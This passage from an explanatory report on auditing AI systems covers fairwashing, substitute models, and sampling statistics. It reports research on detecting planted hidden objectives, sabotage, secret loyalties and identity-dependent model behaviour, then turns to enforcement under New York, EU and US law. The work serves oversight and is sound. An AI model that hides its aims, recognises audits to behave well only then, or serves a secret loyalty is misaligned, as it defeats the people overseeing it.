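Of Grok's 41 answers, at least 21 moved to the right and about 14 to the left. If each of those 35 moves had been equally likely to go either way, 21 or more would have gone right about 16 per cent of the time. The count is weak evidence that Grok moved right overall, and it doesn't measure how far each answer moved. Separating the economic questions from the social ones is more informative, because the two groups moved mostly in opposite directions.

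An auditor who repeats this kind of test should ask every question many times under each prompt. If Grok gives a conservative answer in 12 of 20 runs under the old prompt and 13 of 20 under the new one, changing the prompt probably made little difference.

A company's fix can also leave the cause of a problem unclear. After xAI rewrote the prompt to stop Grok 4 from consulting Elon Musk's views, outsiders still couldn't tell whether training had also pushed the model towards those views.

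### What users can find together

Users know things about their own lives that professional auditors don't, so they can find problems the auditors miss. For example, when researchers asked people with disabilities to review images from AI generators, the reviewers noticed that the programs tended to show disabled people as sad, lonely wheelchair users.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a system to help users do this together. Users compare the images that two prompts produce, see what others have found, and write reports that other users can discuss and verify. Forty-five people spent three weeks using it to audit Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

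The side-by-side comparison is an informal matched-pair test. In an early trial, one person asked for "An African man and his car" and suspected that the model associated certain objects with certain people. They then tried the prompt with "in the U.S." and "in Africa" added. Most participants didn't think to draw on their own experience until the researchers suggested it. Those who drew on it found more to say, for instance about places where they had lived.

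Volunteers are better at discovering a harm than at measuring it. People who have had trouble with a product are more likely to join an audit, so their reports can't show how common the trouble is. An auditor can use a promising report as the first of the five steps and then test it with a larger, more systematic sample.

Users can also learn more as a group than each could alone. Buolamwini describes how Uber's identity check, which compares drivers' selfies with earlier photographs, repeatedly locked out transgender drivers. One driver reported more than 100 checks in 18 months and lost access to the app. That driver couldn't tell whether 100 checks was unusual, but Uber had everyone's records. A few hundred drivers could have made a rough comparison without Uber's help by pooling their own counts.

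The company mostly decides what to do with users' reports. Deng and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on generative AI in industry. The interviewees found the reports useful and could imagine making them part of their work, but this did not commit them to fixing anything. Earlier research found that such staff struggle to turn users' findings into changes. Even staff who want to fix a problem may not have the authority to delay a product.

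When a company runs its own audit, it decides who takes part and what they may test. In 2021 Twitter invited users to look for bias in the algorithm that cropped its images, but Twitter chose which algorithm they could test. A company can also dismiss a single bad image as a fluke, and it can change a model it hosts before anyone repeats the test. With an open model such as Stable Diffusion, users can at least keep a copy and repeat the test on it.

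Users would have more influence if companies had to answer them. A regulator could require a written reply whenever, say, 50 users reproduce the same problem, and could ask for the company's records when the reply is unconvincing. Users would still have to save their prompts, the dates and the full results, or the company could plausibly deny that the problem happened.

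## Guard against concealment by the company or by the model

A well-designed test can still mislead if the system behaves differently for the auditor than for everyone else. The company may show the auditor something other than what its customers use, or the model may have a hidden aim, possibly unknown to the company, that the auditor's questions don't reveal. These problems need different defences, because comparing the auditor's results with what customers get can expose a substitution but not a hidden aim in a model they both use.

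### The Volkswagen case

In the best-known deception of this kind, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. The software was in about 590,000 American vehicles and reportedly in 11 million worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of the affected models dated from 2009, so the scheme got past official tests for about six years.

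The emissions tests were accurate, but they followed a fixed procedure that Volkswagen's software could recognise. AP's *Volkswagen pleads guilty to evading U.S. pollution rules* reports that researchers at West Virginia University found that emissions on the road differed from those in tests. They didn't need the company's code for this. Volkswagen at first denied using such software. It eventually admitted to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and six executives and employees faced charges, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

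An AI company could do the same thing more easily. Volkswagen's software had to detect a test from the car's behaviour, but a company that runs its own model can see which account sent each question.

### Substitute models and altered answers

Researchers call it fairwashing when a company makes an unfair system look fair to an auditor. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, point out that European platforms often answer auditors through a special interface that the platform runs. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between the data from TikTok's official interface and what its users saw. These may be ordinary faults, but nobody would have noticed them without a second source to compare with the interface.

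Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who relies only on the company's interface can't detect a manipulation that meets the fairness standard. Suppose the company knows the auditor's questions and how the auditor will calculate fairness. A test that every company fails is useless, so some set of answers must pass. A dishonest company can return those answers, and the auditor can't distinguish them from a fair company's, no matter how many questions it asks.

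The necessary changes can be very small. In the earlier hiring example, the program needed to select ten more of the 250 applicants in the smaller group to meet the four-fifths rule, so the employer could pass by altering ten of the program's 1,250 answers.

The proposed defence is to compare the company's answers with a source it doesn't control, such as the decisions that real applicants received. The two sources rarely match perfectly. For instance, the auditor may have to guess an applicant's sex from a first name, which will produce some mismatches even if the company is honest. If the matching is right in a fraction p of cases and the company has altered a fraction γ of its answers, the expected share of mismatches is

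γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on a standard set of census data, where matching by name was right 94.2 per cent of the time. In 127 comparisons, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches on average, and a company that altered a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. An auditor who treated 13 or more mismatches as evidence of cheating would wrongly accuse the honest company about 3 or 4 per cent of the time and catch the dishonest one about 94 per cent of the time. If the company altered only 5 per cent of its answers, the chance of catching it would fall to about 54 per cent. The employer who altered ten answers in 1,250 would almost certainly go undetected.

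The auditor must also estimate p from independent data. If the company supplied the figure, it could understate p, and the auditor would then attribute mismatches caused by the company's alterations to poor matching.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes a different check, in which the auditor compares a company's answers with those of models a company would plausibly use for the task. If a lender tells the auditor it would approve many people whom similar lenders reject, the auditor has a reason to investigate. This works only if the auditor's expectations are roughly accurate, and the auditor might suspect an honest company because its model is unusual.

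A company could also pass the audit with a fair model and then replace it. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) explains that an auditor can guard against this by repeating the original questions later. The replacement can still pass if it gives the same answers to those questions, so the auditor should add new ones each time. The paper leaves open whether any practical method can withstand determined manipulation.

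Ordinary customer accounts are the simplest independent source of evidence about a chatbot. Volunteers could use them to put the auditor's questions to the public product many times and compare the spread of answers. If only the company's staff use a model, no such accounts exist, so the auditor has to rely on server records and interviews.

### How many random checks are enough

Auditors can also check real cases at random. If misconduct occurs in a fraction r of cases, the chance that n random checks include at least one instance is

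1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

When misconduct occurs in 1 per cent of cases, 100 checks find at least one instance with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and 300 checks do so with probability 95 per cent. Rarer misconduct takes many more:

| Share of cases with misconduct | Chance of finding any in 100 checks | Chance in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
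| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the share of cases. An auditor who finds no problems in n checks can be 95 per cent confident only that the share of problem cases is below about 3/n. If a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day, an auditor could find no problems in 300 checks even if almost a million answers a day are bad.

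These figures hold only if nobody can recognise the checks. If a company recognises nine checks in ten and behaves properly during those, only 30 of 300 checks can reveal misconduct, and the chance of finding misconduct that occurs in 1 per cent of cases falls from 95 to 26 per cent. If the company recognises every check, as Volkswagen's software was designed to do, no number of checks will reveal the misconduct. Detection also depends on the reviewer, since one who overlooks half the misconduct has a 78 per cent chance of finding any in 300 unrecognised checks.

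Timing matters too, because misconduct may be concentrated in a short period, as Grok's "white genocide" replies were. An auditor who asked 300 questions on one random day of the year would have a 1 in 365 chance of testing the model on any particular day. Asking one question on each of 300 random days would raise the chance to 82 per cent.

Auditors are more likely to catch cheating if they check where a company would have most reason to cheat. Suppose the auditor of the dishonest employer could find out what really happened to 100 applicants. The chance of including at least one of the ten altered answers would be 57 per cent if the applicants came from the whole pool, and over 99 per cent if they all came from the smaller group where the employer had most reason to cheat.

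Experts disagree about how much to rely on random sampling. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling is good for measuring what a system commonly does, but Steinhardt's objection is decisive for the rare abuses that matter most. If a model would act against its users only in a constitutional crisis, random checks in ordinary years would miss that behavior.

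### Searching for a planted aim

A hidden aim in a model can come from outside the company that built it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get around the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne consider a systematic political bias fairly easy to detect with standard tests. They consider a backdoor harder to detect because the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. A sophisticated secret loyalty would be the hardest, because the model could pursue someone's interests in many situations without a fixed trigger.

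Researchers can test how well auditors detect hidden aims by planting one in a model and asking others to look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in AI training, even by exploiting the graders' faults, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was or how the model had learned it. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

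The three teams with deeper access found the objective, and the fourth did not. The successful teams studied the model's internal activity, searched its training data and tried unusual prompts. This suggests that deeper access helps, but one unsuccessful team is weak evidence, since it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data also included documents about the graders' faults, which gave anyone who could search it a large clue.

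People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a follow-up in which AI agents replaced the human teams. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Tools for studying the model's internal activity and searching its training data were again essential. Anthropic had developed the agents partly on the same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

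*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used 56 versions of an open model. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

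The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. Tools that looked inside the model generally helped less, which seems to conflict with the earlier results. One reason is that the agent often failed to use the evidence it had. In one case, a tool pointed to features connected with programming contests, but the agent didn't work out that the model was cheating on programming tests. Another tool, meant to make the model more honest, led it to admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

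Deeper access therefore helps only if auditors have the skill and time to use it. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Across all tools, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time against the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent against the hardest, and nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden aim would resemble.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment in which human judgement still added a lot. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and scores identified only one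 of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations usually flagged the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence.

That result is encouraging about careless or open misbehaviour, but much less reassuring about a secret loyalty, because Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and one of them wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. The auditor also worked at Anthropic and normally does this job there.

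### Detecting a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, ran the most direct test of whether auditors could find a secret loyalty. They trained small open models to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. The models did this only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The behaviour appeared about 70 per cent of the time in suitable conversations, but at most once in 100 trials when the conversation concerned a different politician.

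The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, giving the auditor different amounts of information:

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician the model serves | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

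The last row is less discouraging than it looks, because an auditor can try more than once. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 30 attempts have a 96 per cent chance of revealing the loyalty. An auditor worried about concentrated power also has obvious suspects, including the company's chief executive, its largest owners and the governments it works for. But when the researchers mixed the harmful training examples with much more harmless data, the success rate with a known politician fell to between 0 and 3 per cent, although the loyalty remained.

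An auditor who doesn't know whom the model serves could test every plausible person under every plausible condition. With 200 people, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger call such a search computationally prohibitive. A frontier company could probably afford it, but thinking of the right condition to test may be harder.

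Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how concerning conversations were in random samples of 100 from the training data. When 12.5 per cent of the data was harmful, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them came from the harmful part. At 3.1 per cent, three got the highest rating, and one came from the harmful part. One such conversation might be enough to start an investigation. However, these numbers are very small, and the rating missed many harmful examples. At the higher proportion, a sample of 100 would contain about 12 harmful conversations, so fewer than half of them got the highest rating.

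More sophisticated attackers might also use training data that looks innocent. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that tools that study a model's internal activity may confuse loyalty to someone with ordinary knowledge about that person, and that an attacker inside the company could tamper with the system that monitors the model. It therefore recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the models they evaluate, and that developers restrict access to the training process for everyone, including executives.

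A related conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argues that governance and public scrutiny can deal with openly declared loyalties, but that secret ones require technical solutions because they are meant to evade oversight. This distinction is too sharp, because access logs and protected employees may expose a secret loyalty that no test of the finished model would find. Lamerton and Roger's auditors did much better with the training data than with the model alone, which strengthens the case for inspecting training records.

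### Models that respond to who is asking

Even without a planted aim, a model may treat an auditor differently from an ordinary user. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, summarises a study of this that Transluce published in August 2026. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The models predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard questions, graded answers and handled borderline requests.

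The average effects were small but statistically clear. Compared with ordinary users, well-known AI people got:

- predictions in which the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it said
- estimates of its chance of solving a hard question that were 1.5 points lower
- grades that were 0.11 points lower out of 10

Some individual effects were much larger. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the industry, suspicion rose by 14 points. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training.

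The pattern extended beyond Anthropic's models. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when the user appeared to be Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in its written reasoning in 30 per cent of cases, but the latest Claude and GPT models tested did so in less than 3 per cent, even though their behaviour still changed. An auditor who reads only the reasoning would therefore miss the effect.

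Zhong and colleagues say the reduced suspicion can be read as a mild form of secret loyalty. That stretches the term, since nobody seems to have planted the behaviour on purpose. Intent matters when deciding whom to blame, but a model that gives certain people special treatment could be dangerous even if nobody intended it. The study doesn't show such a danger, because it mostly measured short answers to fixed questions rather than how models perform important work.

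Auditors have a practical reason to hide who they are. In a repeat of the study using GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the second-largest effect was for an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An auditor's employer alone might therefore change the results. Auditors should run the same tests under both ordinary names and their own. They could also adapt the matched-pair method to look for favouritism by sending identical requests that appear to come from the company's chief executive, a rival's chief executive and an unknown customer.

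### How much a clean result is worth

A clean result should make a hidden aim seem less likely, but how much less depends on how often the audit would have found one. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden aim, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds 58 per cent of hidden aims, the best rate in AuditBench, the remaining suspicion after a clean result is

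(0.1 × 0.42) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 per cent. If it finds only 22 per cent, the average for the hardest models, the suspicion falls only to 8 per cent. Even these figures are generous, because AuditBench's agent knew that every model had something to find and could make ten guesses. Planted aims may also be unusually easy or hard to find compared with real ones.

Auditors could measure their own success rate with the researchers' method. In a secure environment, a separate team would plant harmless hidden preferences in several copies of the company's model and mix those copies with unaltered ones. If the auditors found only four of ten planted preferences, their report should give that figure beside any statement that they found nothing in the real model. A regulator could then see that the audit might easily have missed a secret loyalty, and require a closer examination of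 the training records before the model goes to an army or a ministry.

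## Publish the findings and attach consequences

Even a damning audit changes little unless somebody can read it and act on it. Audits of frontier models are too new to show what usually follows them. Better evidence comes from laws on hiring software and online platforms, and from an anti-corruption programme in Brazil.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. In *NYC Local Law 144*, Langley (2026) lists an employer's main duties: commissioning an independent bias audit every year, publishing a summary of the results, and notifying candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

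The summary gives selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it. A rejected applicant could still use the published ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, which gives an employer with bad results a good reason not to publish them.

Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for these documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

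An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also use no tool or use one that it considers exempt, so the numbers don't establish that almost every employer was breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

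The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If half did, the 18 that published would be about 9 per cent of those that should have, but if only 20 did, they would be 90 per cent. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance".

Discretion also distorts the published results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios Wright's team collected were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair, or employers with poor results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

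The city could fix much of this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short annual declaration. The employer would state that it uses no automated tool, explain why it considers its tool exempt, or say where to find the audit of its covered tool. Failing to file would itself be a breach, and inspectors could check a sample of the claimed exemptions.

### What the published audits leave out

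Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city kept no public collection of them. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared.

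Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues found that the missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 400 men and 72 of 400 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. It also selects 20 of 200 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 200 are women, the tool selects 92 of 600 women and the ratio falls to 0.77.

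For tools that give each applicant a score, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer with 1,000 applicants may interview only the top 50. Equal numbers of men and women could score above the median while almost all of the top 50 are men, and the audit would not show the disparity.

Pooling can hide bias too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers and doesn't separate results by position. Say a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for office jobs. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.6 for each kind of job, but 1 when the data are pooled.

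*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law doesn't settle how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect or how they should interpret it. An auditor who wants to please a client can therefore choose the most flattering method and still follow the rules.

### Who checks the employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurate its reviews were.

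The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17. These were only potential breaches, because outsiders often can't tell whether a tool is covered. But disagreement over definitions alone can't easily explain a gap of 17 to 1.

Relying on complaints was likely to fail because non-compliant employers leave out the notice that should tell applicants about the software. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the comptroller found little proactive enforcement, incomplete records and inadequate reviews of the audits themselves. The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

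That promise is the main development since the comptroller's review. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers who advise employers, still described the enforcement gaps and reported no rewrite of the law. They contrast it with Illinois's law, which since January has required notice of AI in employment decisions and prohibited its discriminatory use. An Illinois employer can therefore break the law if its tool discriminates, even if it has completed all the required paperwork.

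### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers far fewer companies, but much larger ones. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and take steps to reduce the systemic risks they create, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. The European Commission publishes a list of the companies covered, so anyone can check whether a company with no report was required to produce one.

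Each company must hire an independent auditor every year at its own expense. The Act bars fees that depend on the result, and it bars auditors who have recently sold the company other services related to the matters under audit. However, it lets a company keep the same auditor for ten years, compared with three in Gujarat. The process then has four steps:

1. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with recommendations unless the opinion is fully positive.
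2. Within a month, the company must say how it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't.
3. The company sends the full reports to the Commission and its national regulator.
4. Within three months of receiving the audit, the company publishes a version from which it may remove confidential information.

This improves on Illinois's AI law, under which the Attorney General gets a redacted copy.

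The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors generally found that platforms met most of the duties tested but failed some. In several reports, they gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, since the Commission might soon have contradicted them, but it left readers without an independent view on the questions that worried the Commission most.

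### Data for outside researchers

Because auditors can be timid, the Act also lets researchers check the platforms directly. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests and are studying systemic risks may use public data, such as posts and share counts.

Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for data that isn't public. A national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, checks the researcher's independence, funding, security arrangements and reasons for wanting the data. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform can ask for changes if the request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides.

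This avoids a weakness of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the company chooses who gets access. It works only if companies comply. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company may answer before the Commission makes any decision.

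### The fine against X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Elon Musk's X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, the first fine under the Act. The Commission found that X's blue check marks misled users because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check, that X's archive of advertisements lacked necessary information, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

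The proceedings began almost a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits didn't start the case. In December 2025, the Commission also settled part of its case against TikTok without a fine when TikTok made binding commitments to improve its advertising archive.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its breaches, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026, in Czech) reports that X has half a year to comply. That puts the deadline at about January 2027, more than three years after the case opened. A researcher who wanted X's data to study the June 2024 European elections would have had to wait until long after the vote.

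Musk is trying to have the fine overturned. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government will join the challenge. Few companies can count on such help, and it makes the Act politically harder to enforce even if the courts uphold the fine. The accepted plan matters more to researchers than the fine because they need the data.

### When a penalty deters

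A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the company has to pay, F is the penalty and G is the gain. Under Local Law 144, the first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. For 250 working days, the maximum is

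$500 + (249 × $1,500) = $374,000

Missing notices to candidates are separate violations, so the total penalty could be higher. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The table uses an assumed saving of $20,000 for an employer that skips its audit, and an assumed gain of €100 million for a platform with a turnover of €10 billion that commits a breach. It uses a 1 in 17 chance of detection during a review, because the New York department found one possible breach where the comptroller found 17.

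| Situation | Gain | Penalty | Chance of paying | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer under review, one violation | $20,000 | $500 | 1 in 17 | $29 |
| Employer under review, a year of violations | $20,000 | $374,000 | 1 in 17 | $22,000 |
| The same, if the city reviews 1 employer in 100 | $20,000 | $374,000 | 1 in 1,700 | $220 |
| Platform, weak enforcement | €100 million | €600 million | 10% | €60 million |
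| Platform, strong enforcement | €100 million | €600 million | 50% | €300 million |

New York's maximum penalties are just large enough to deter an employer that expects a review, and only if the city charges for every day of a violation. Most employers can expect not to be reviewed, so the law barely deters them. To change that, the city would have to catch and charge more than about 1 in 19 of them. Hiring more inspectors would do more good than doubling the fine.

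For the European platform, the maximum fine deters the breach if the chance of paying it is above one in six. Delay raises that threshold. If the breach earns €100 million a year for three years before the Commission acts, the gain is €300 million and the chance must exceed one half. The Commission can also charge up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day that a company defies a decision. For this platform that is about €1.4 million a day, or €500 million a year, so it would lose heavily by continuing after the Commission had ruled. However, companies may reasonably expect a fine below the maximum.

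The calculation leaves out several things that help enforcement. Companies care about their reputations, many managers obey the law out of habit or conviction, and a fine may invite lawsuits from customers. It also leaves out the most serious abuses. A fine of 6 per cent of turnover wouldn't deter an executive who could take over a government, and nobody could collect it after a successful coup. Inspectors have to find such abuses early, and regulators have to remove the means of continuing them, perhaps by suspending the use of a model or taking away the executive's access to it.

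### When publicity works

Publishing an audit can have consequences even without a fine if readers have some power over the person it criticises. Brazil provides unusually good evidence because in 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. It published the findings and sent them to the media.

*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared municipalities audited before the 2004 elections with others audited afterwards, 373 in all according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*. The lottery made the two groups similar, but only voters in the first could read the findings before they voted. Ferraz and Finan could therefore compare mayors whose audits revealed the same amount of corruption, some before the election and some after.

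In an earlier version of the study, Ferraz and Finan estimated that the audits reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 per cent, for example from 40 in 100 to 32. The effect was larger in places with a local radio station. Radio also helped mayors whose audits found no corruption, so voters seem to have responded to the findings and not just to the fact of an audit.

Later research suggests that voters were only part of the explanation. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that municipalities audited in the past had 8 per cent less corruption in later audits, and that an audit raised the chance of legal action afterwards by 20 per cent. They attributed most of the reduction to the fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences. In another Brazilian experiment, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) studied municipalities where the government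 had temporarily raised the yearly chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Corruption in public purchasing fell, but they found no improvement in health services.

Publicity doesn't always change votes. Dunning and colleagues (2019) combined six coordinated trials in which researchers gave voters information about politicians' performance, and found no average effect on how people voted. The Brazilian audits may have worked better because they came from a credible public body, reported specific misconduct and reached whole towns by radio, so people could discuss the findings.

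Several of these conditions are missing from AI audits. Brazilian mayors couldn't choose their auditors or edit the reports, and voters could remove the mayors within months. Only directors and shareholders vote on who heads an AI company. A summary on an employer's careers page is also much less prominent than a report on local radio.

A regulator could recreate some of the conditions by using a lottery to choose models or internal projects for deeper audits, then publishing the results in a standard format while readers can still act on them. For example, a ministry should see the audit before it renews a contract, and shareholders before they elect directors.

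### The American route through general law

The United States has no federal law requiring audits of frontier developers, so government agencies and campaign groups are using older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

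The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating leading AI companies. The inquiry also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Somebody should check the evaluators, but an agency that can demand an evaluator's documents can also discourage criticism of companies the government favours or encourage criticism of those it dislikes.

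The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each demand runs to 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them.

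These powers reach records that a voluntary auditor might never see, and a company can't redact a document merely because it is embarrassing. The penalties are weaker, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order against the company and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. These penalties can be very large. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue, over breaches of a 2012 order. The settlement also required regular outside assessments of its privacy programme.

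Consumer law covers some abuses of power better than others. If a company advertises a chatbot as politically neutral while secretly training it to favour a party, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. Consumer law is less suited to a case where a chief executive lets forty people use a secret model to gain influence over the government, because no consumer has bought anything or believed a false advertisement.

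States have gone further and asked courts to restrict AI development. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards.

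In the broadest case, filed on 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The complaint relies heavily on executives' own warnings that AI could destroy civilisation.

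The nonprofits are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses people across the board, known as artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
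- putting powerful models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that the companies may be unable to control

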